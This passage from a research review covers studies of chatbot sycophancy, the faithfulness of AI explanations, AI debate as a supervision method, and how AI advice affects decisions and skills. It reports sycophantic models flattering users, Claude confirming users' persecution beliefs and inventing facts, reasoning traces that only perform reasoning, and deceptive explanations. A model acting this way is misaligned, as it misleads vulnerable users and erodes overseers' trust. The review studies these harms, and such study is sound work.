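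The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Views became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number puzzle, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than enthusiasm.

These effects came from chatbots instructed to validate or challenge their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that the ordinary models in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes.

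### When a sycophantic AI makes choices less extreme

Conlon and Schwardmann measured how ordinary sycophancy affects 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how much tax someone owes. Most of the decisions involved real payments. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to help them feel confident in that leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes.

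The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 tasks, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Yet it drew people away from their leanings. When sharing $3 with a stranger, for example, some people lean towards sending little and others towards sending a substantial amount. Across all the tasks, the decisions of opposing groups like these were 1.03 standard deviations apart without AI. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

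The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest widening was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, and it was only marginally significant. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

People may become less extreme after mostly supportive advice because they already know the reasons for their own leaning. If the homeowner wants a heat pump to help the climate, hearing more about emissions changes little, but one sentence about her draughty walls may tell her something new. Conlon and Schwardmann favour this kind of explanation. They add that some flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that people may take into account that an AI tends to agree with them.

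The advice was useful at least on tasks with a right answer, where people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than without AI. They were also more certain of their answers. On questions of preference, a smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, because someone with good reasons for giving a stranger most of her money may have been talked into giving less.

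With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap between opposing groups was about the same as without AI. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the moderating effect but did not push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot also raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did, while the improvement in accuracy was, if anything, smaller. This is a mild form of the problem Batista and Griffiths describe, in which confidence grows faster than knowledge.

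Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary chatbot in the experiment was more sycophantic than about two-thirds of them. All 54 gave more support than opposition.

### Why do the results differ?

The experiments compared different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| Study | AI compared with | Task | What it measured |
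|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Other ways of choosing examples | Number puzzle | Finding the rule, confidence |
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving AI | Personal conflicts | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets, questioning AI | Political issues | Extremity and certainty of views |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | 30 decisions, mostly economic | Choices, accuracy, certainty |

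Ordinary chatbots did not, on average, make people's views or choices more extreme in studies that compared them with using no AI or having an unrelated chat. The harmful effects appeared when researchers told the chatbot to validate people, or compared it with one that challenged them. The results on personal conflicts are still relevant to ordinary chatbots, because the approving chatbot in the live chats endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

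Sycophancy does more damage in tasks where the most useful information is something the user would not want to hear. In the number puzzle, a participant whose guess was too narrow could correct it only by seeing a triple that contradicted it, and a confirming chatbot never showed her one. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only the user's account, and the sycophantic replies tended to leave out the other person's side. In the economic decisions, even the ordinary chatbot's mostly supportive advice included many opposing considerations, and the chatbot could also help with the calculations.

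The experiments also differ in whether the added confidence was justified. On the economic tasks with right answers, it was at least partly justified, because accuracy also improved. In the number puzzle, confidence rose among people who had mostly failed to find the rule. People who feel more in the right about a quarrel may or may not be justified. A proper test would compare an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot in disputes where independent judges had heard both sides, and none of these experiments did that.

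### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees?

The evidence on what users want also seems to conflict. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot. Participants in the experiments on political views also preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the one that challenged them. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was marginally significant.

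In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the ordinary one for both satisfaction (3.76 compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

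People therefore seem to like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots give them, and to gain nothing from more. Both Cheng and colleagues and Rathje and colleagues found a preference for sycophancy because they compared agreeable chatbots with ones that disapproved or disagreed. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference because they compared ordinary agreement with extra agreement.

Users who prefer other chatbots to the accuracy-first version may be giving up some reliability. In a separate test by Naveed and Fain, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the models to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. The people who rated the chatbots had not seen this test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. They may have disliked the accuracy-first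 version's tone rather than its independence.

People can enjoy an AI's agreement without being more influenced by it. In a study by Frantzi and colleagues, most of the 616 participants, all in the UK, had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. People whose conversations were sycophantic felt more positive and thought the AI had been more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. This is only a correlation, and there were few non-sycophantic conversations to compare with, because 87% to 98% were sycophantic, depending on the AI's instructions. The researchers also counted heavily softened disagreement as sycophancy, so a conversation could count as sycophantic even if the AI argued against the person's view.

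A company that relies on user ratings therefore has little reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, but it may lose approval if it makes the chatbot much less so. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 to see how often such problems arise in ordinary use. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations for three risks: that the AI could distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for her, or take over personal decisions.

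The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A conversation counted as severe if, for instance, the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In 0.048%, or about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that the AI had endorsed. This second group includes conversations with only moderate potential to distort beliefs, so it is not a subset of the first.

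The most common cause was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things the AI could not know, such as what another person was thinking. Invented facts were less common. In some conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Users often asked for this confirmation and then built on it, which resembles the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

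The risk was highest when people sought personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, so user ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem.

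Even a very low rate can affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. But the rate is uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. That range includes cases where Claude rated a moderate conversation as severe, and even a few such errors could greatly change the count of something so rare. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe.

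The figures also don't show how many of these beliefs Claude caused. Someone who thinks the government is following her may have believed it for years before opening a chatbot, and the study had no control group to show what users would have believed without Claude. But users can act on bad advice without mentioning it in the conversation, so Sharma and colleagues think actual harm is probably more common than they detected.

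The three risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The researchers don't know whether this was because the model changed, its users changed, or different kinds of people sent feedback. They had to analyse each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether the severe cases came from many people having one bad conversation each or from a few people returning every day.

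## Do explanations from AI help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

People who can't rely on a chatbot's agreement can still ask it to explain its reasons. Whether the explanation helps them spot a wrong answer depends on what kind it is.

Suppose the chatbot tells the homeowner that a heat pump would cost £1,000 a year to run, and she asks why. It might answer that modern heat pumps are efficient and suit houses like hers. This makes the figure sound plausible, but it would do the same for a wrong figure. The chatbot might instead report what led it to that figure, such as an average from a manufacturer's website. Or it might give her a calculation she can check. Her house needs 12,000 units of heat a year, the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, and electricity costs 25p a unit. She can compare the 12,000 with her gas bills and do the sum herself.

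Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what drove the output. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a reasoning trace, the text that some models write before answering, as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. Many traces are not faithful in this sense. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models and found that the answer was often fixed before the trace reached it, and that the models then continued to produce what looked like reasoning. Users may not realise this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answers.

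Even an explanation that accurately reports how an AI reached its answer doesn't show whether the answer is right. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are right, and a convincing explanation comes with 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones. Someone who reads a convincing explanation should still be 80% sure of the answer, because right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with one. Now suppose she can run a check that 95% of the right answers pass but only 20% of the wrong ones do. If an answer passes, she can be 95% sure it is right. An explanation can reliably reduce overreliance only if it makes a check like this possible.

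### The cost of checking

In many early studies, the AI was much more accurate than its users, so an explanation could raise their scores just by getting them to defer to the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used an AI about as accurate as people. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Those with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases in the review.

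On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% without explanations and 88% with them. The score barely changed because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had the same two effects on the logic questions, but on the book reviews they helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot. Explanations written by a human expert didn't significantly improve scores either.

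Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a task where explanations helped. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route had no clear effect on how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers in small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer in the largest ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting, and no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

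Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by how people weigh effort against its benefits. Suppose a right answer is worth £1 to someone, and the AI solves 80% of mazes correctly. If she accepts every suggestion, she gets an average of 80p per maze for no effort. Solving each maze herself takes effort she values at 40p, which leaves her 60p. If checking a route takes only 5p of effort and catches every mistake, she has to solve only the fifth of the mazes that the AI gets wrong, which adds an average of 8p of effort per maze. She is left with 100 − 5 − 8 = 87p, so checking is the best choice. But if checking takes 20p of effort, she is left with 72p and does better to accept everything.

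This account also explains why highlighting made no difference in the small mazes. They take so little effort to solve that it isn't worth checking the answer any other way. The account predicts that people will check more when more is at stake. If a right answer is worth £5, accepting every answer earns £4, while checking at a cost of 20p earns £4.72. In a further experiment, people did accept fewer wrong answers when each right one paid 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

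The two sets of results are therefore consistent. Checking whether highlighted phrases support a verdict on a beer takes about as much work as reading the review, so the explanation saves the reader no effort. The mazes were also a favourable test for explanations, because every wrong answer came with a route that visibly broke the rules, whereas a language model can support a wrong answer with an explanation that has no visible fault.

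### Which answers can an explanation verify?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Highlighting supporting text does this in some cases but not others. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the critic liked the film overall.

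Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't, and in the remaining three, they did so even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies knowing how each had turned out, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of judgement.

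On their view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct the argument afterwards, and that argument can still be a good check on the answer. Faithful explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults in a model. For some decisions, no explanation can provide a check, because the answer doesn't exist yet. A judge who reads that a prediction of reoffending was based on the defendant's age and record can't verify the prediction, however faithful the explanation is.

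### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers by default, and their explanations read well whether or not the answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 people read a model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. Between a right answer and a wrong one, people rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

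In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Short ones made people more confident in the answer than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A", and long ones made them more confident still. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording that expressed doubt when the model's confidence was low did help. Even then, people's final answers were no more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted with a better one.

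An explanation can also make a false claim more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Wrong verdicts without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

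Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. However, explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the reason given, even if true, wouldn't have established the verdict, a flaw readers can check for without knowing the facts.

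The trivia results should be treated with some caution. In one example, the paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines don't depend on this item.

### Sources and contradictions

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources worked better than explanations. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column below estimates how people would score if they accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time.

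| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score in the experiment | Estimated score with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations can still improve decisions without making people better at spotting errors. If the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, people would score higher with explanations than with sources, because accepting every answer would then be a good strategy.

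People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the sources chatbots cite. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

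Some of the AI's explanations contradicted themselves. In one case, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. Even so, 69.7% is surprisingly high, since checking required only reading to the end and doing a simple division.

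### Showing people the model's reasoning

Newer models can show much more of their work. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave problems from India's engineering entrance exam to 125 people with a high school education, few of whom could solve them. Each person judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

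| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. This is milder than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Only the one-sided argument, written afterwards to justify the answer, went with higher acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Each group had 25 people, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

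### Arguments from two opposing sides

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. One reason to expect this is that a one-sided explanation often doesn't let people check the answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. Highlighting the route to one exit doesn't help much, but highlighting the routes to all three lets people compare them. Similarly, the homeowner can't tell from a heat pump's running costs alone whether it would be cheaper than a boiler.

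An opponent can also point out flaws that a reader would miss. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debates between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results since then. In the first experiments, short debates about a text did not help judges. Debates worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Greater persuasiveness may be less dangerous when an opponent has it too. But when the debaters had no information that the judges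 lacked, judges did not consistently do better than when they answered without a debate.

Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They recruited people so that about half started with a mistaken view of the general subject. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words. After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

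The improvement in the debate group was statistically significant, but that group started lower. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each. Readers of a debate still chose the false statement about four times in ten. Combining several people's judgements as votes weighted by confidence helped, and the combined decisions went from 45.8% correct before the debates to 65.3% after. Discussing the debate with other people brought no further improvement.

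People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. Of all the participants who read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. The confident group was still slightly overconfident, but confidence after a debate was more useful than confidence after longer explanations.

People may also reject a right answer after seeing the case against it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew the solution judged 61.5% of answers correctly after seeing both sides, compared with 80.0% after seeing only the answer. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time did better with both sides, at 64.0% compared with 47.4%. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a good case against a right answer gives someone who already knows it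 a reason to doubt, while someone who is unsure has more to gain from seeing what could be wrong.

The danger is clearer when language models judge the debates. Most of the models Carro and colleagues tested did not benefit, and one small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% correct to 47.5%. People did not benefit overall either when Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both possible verdicts. Opposing arguments seem to help most when the debaters know more than the judge and can expose errors the judge is able to recognise, because a judge who can't recognise them sees two plausible cases instead of one.

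### Learning a subject or feeling informed

A good explanation might also teach people enough to judge the next answer themselves, but feeling that they understand is poor evidence that they can. When the AI in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong, adding an explanation raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

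Clearer explanations don't necessarily help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested redesigned reasoning steps for mathematical word problems. People found them more useful and easier to use than the standard ones, but were not significantly better at judging the answers or more likely to correct them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that even an accurate reasoning trace can make an error hard to find. In the exam experiment, when people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong.

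The experiments on historical summaries found that people can learn facts from AI, but remembering facts is different from judging a new claim. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this by asking some people a related question after the debate. For example, someone who had read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might have to say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These people chose the true statement 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The margin of error on the 58.4% runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have learned something or nothing. They also answered straight after reading, and the crash question required only knowing that such aircraft had flown commercially, not finding a flaw in a new argument.

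## Do AI predictions and advice improve decisions, and what happens to people's own skill?

Breast cancer screening provides some of the clearest evidence that AI can improve an important decision. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot signs of cancer.

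*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers found at the screening or in the period after it, compared with 73.8% without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

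The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (about 82 women compared with 93), a fall of 12%. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which it was designed to test for, but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nonetheless presents the fall as an established benefit.

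AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm. But AI-supported screening was better at finding invasive cancers, not the early "in situ" kind that is more likely to be harmless. Longer follow-up would show whether finding these cancers sooner saves lives.

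### When do people and AI do better together?

The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to what the AI could do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

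The outcome depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows the contrast well because it used the same design and an equally accurate AI for two tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
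|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 birds, people corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they made wrong, but for every 100 hotel reviews, they made 4 more wrong than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

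The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI led to losses when the task was to choose between fixed options (−0.27 standard deviations) and to gains when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain could be due to chance, because few experiments covered creative tasks, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. In creative work, a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance.

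The pooled experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them tested the kind of chatbots people use now. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, human involvement should lower the AI's score on more decisions. Experts may still add something. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were close enough to that of two radiologists to count as no worse. But newer studies, such as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on 30 kinds of decision, often don't measure how well the AI would have done alone.

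### Forecasting with an assistant

Forecasting is a good test of advice because neither the person nor the AI can look up the answer. In November 2023, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people six questions about the following month, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea. Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models at the time. The researchers told one group's model to follow the methods of "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and the other group's to be overconfident and ignore base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. A control group had an older, weaker model told not to give forecasts.

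People's errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% smaller with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network strongly affected this comparison. Without it, errors were 41% smaller with the careful assistant and 29% smaller with the biased one.

The deliberately biased assistant probably helped because even a poor forecast of roughly the right size could save people from huge mistakes. When the researchers asked it directly, its prediction for the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide was only 46% too high. Many people have no idea whether that number is in the thousands or the millions, and the assistant's users made far smaller errors on it than the control group did. But the assistant predicted nearly six times the true number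 of migrants, and its users did hardly better than the control group on that question.

The researchers found no consistent evidence for their worry that people using the same assistant would give forecasts too similar for averaging to cancel out individual errors. The assistants also did not consistently help weak forecasters more than strong ones. The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows only the benefit of a capable adviser over a weak one that refuses to forecast.

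### Accepting answers without scrutiny

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, controlled whether the AI's advice was right, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants in the AI group could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o for each of seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

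In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the AI solved 71.0% of them when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77.0% among people with access to the AI and 65.3% among those without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

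Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. We can't tell from the figures how closely people checked each answer, because some may have tried to check the AI and missed the mistake. Accepting the AI's answers may also have been reasonable, since participants didn't know anyone had tampered with it and an ordinary chatbot would probably have solved most of the puzzles.

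The harm depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right half the time, the two scores average about 51%, slightly better than the 45.8% people managed alone. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 67%. They would fall short of 90% mainly because they attempted nearly half of the puzzles without consulting the AI, not because they accepted its mistakes. With an accurate AI, underreliance can therefore lower scores more than overreliance does.

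In a third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in a group without payments or feedback, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% without AI. Across all the puzzles they did with AI, they scored 63.3%, about the same as they did alone. Because the same people got both payments and feedback, the experiment can't show which made them more careful.

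People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow these wrong answers. In the second, which tested time pressure, intelligence made no clear difference to how often people followed the AI.

### What people can do without the AI

People need their own skills for when an AI is wrong or unavailable, even if accepting its answers improves their decisions today. A randomised experiment at a large Turkish high school tested how practising with AI affects those skills. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes how nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used textbooks and class notes, a second used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third used a tutoring version that gave hints but not the answer.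 Everyone later took a test without AI, and KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports the results.

| Chatbot | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | About the same |

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor version largely prevented the harm to learning, but it did not improve test scores, even though its users had solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI. Judging either chatbot by practice results alone would therefore have been misleading.

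AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics. Those who got help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those who got no help improved by 1.85%. This conflicts less than it seems to with the Turkish study, where the students without AI had their textbooks and notes. AI help can be much better than no help but no better than ordinary study materials.

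*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. AI improved their performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and gave up more often. Liu suggests that using AI leads people to expect immediate answers, so they get less practice at working through difficulties.

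Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested software developers who were learning to use an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Engineer's Codex, the 26 developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than the 26 without it. The AI group typically finished the task in about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on finding and fixing errors in code, the skill a developer most needs for checking an AI's work. The groups were small, and the quiz measured learning from a single short task, so the study can't show whether developers who use AI for months catch up or fall further behind.

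All of these experiments assigned the AI at random, but they tested people who were learning or solving short tasks. The evidence that experienced professionals lose existing skills is weaker. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look inside the body, became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after they started using AI. But the study was observational and compared examinations done without AI before and after the technology arrived, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the decline.

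*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) finds stronger evidence that AI helps endoscopists while they are using it than that it erodes their skill, because the evidence of benefit includes randomised trials of colonoscopy. Both effects can be real. Suppose a doctor finds abnormalities in 30 of every 100 patients without AI and 36 with it, but after a year of relying on AI finds only 24 without it. Her patients are then better off overall only if she uses AI in more than half of her examinations. To measure the loss of skill properly, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

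### Could good advice reduce what everyone knows?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how AI advice that helps each person could erode the knowledge everyone shares if people stop working things out for themselves.

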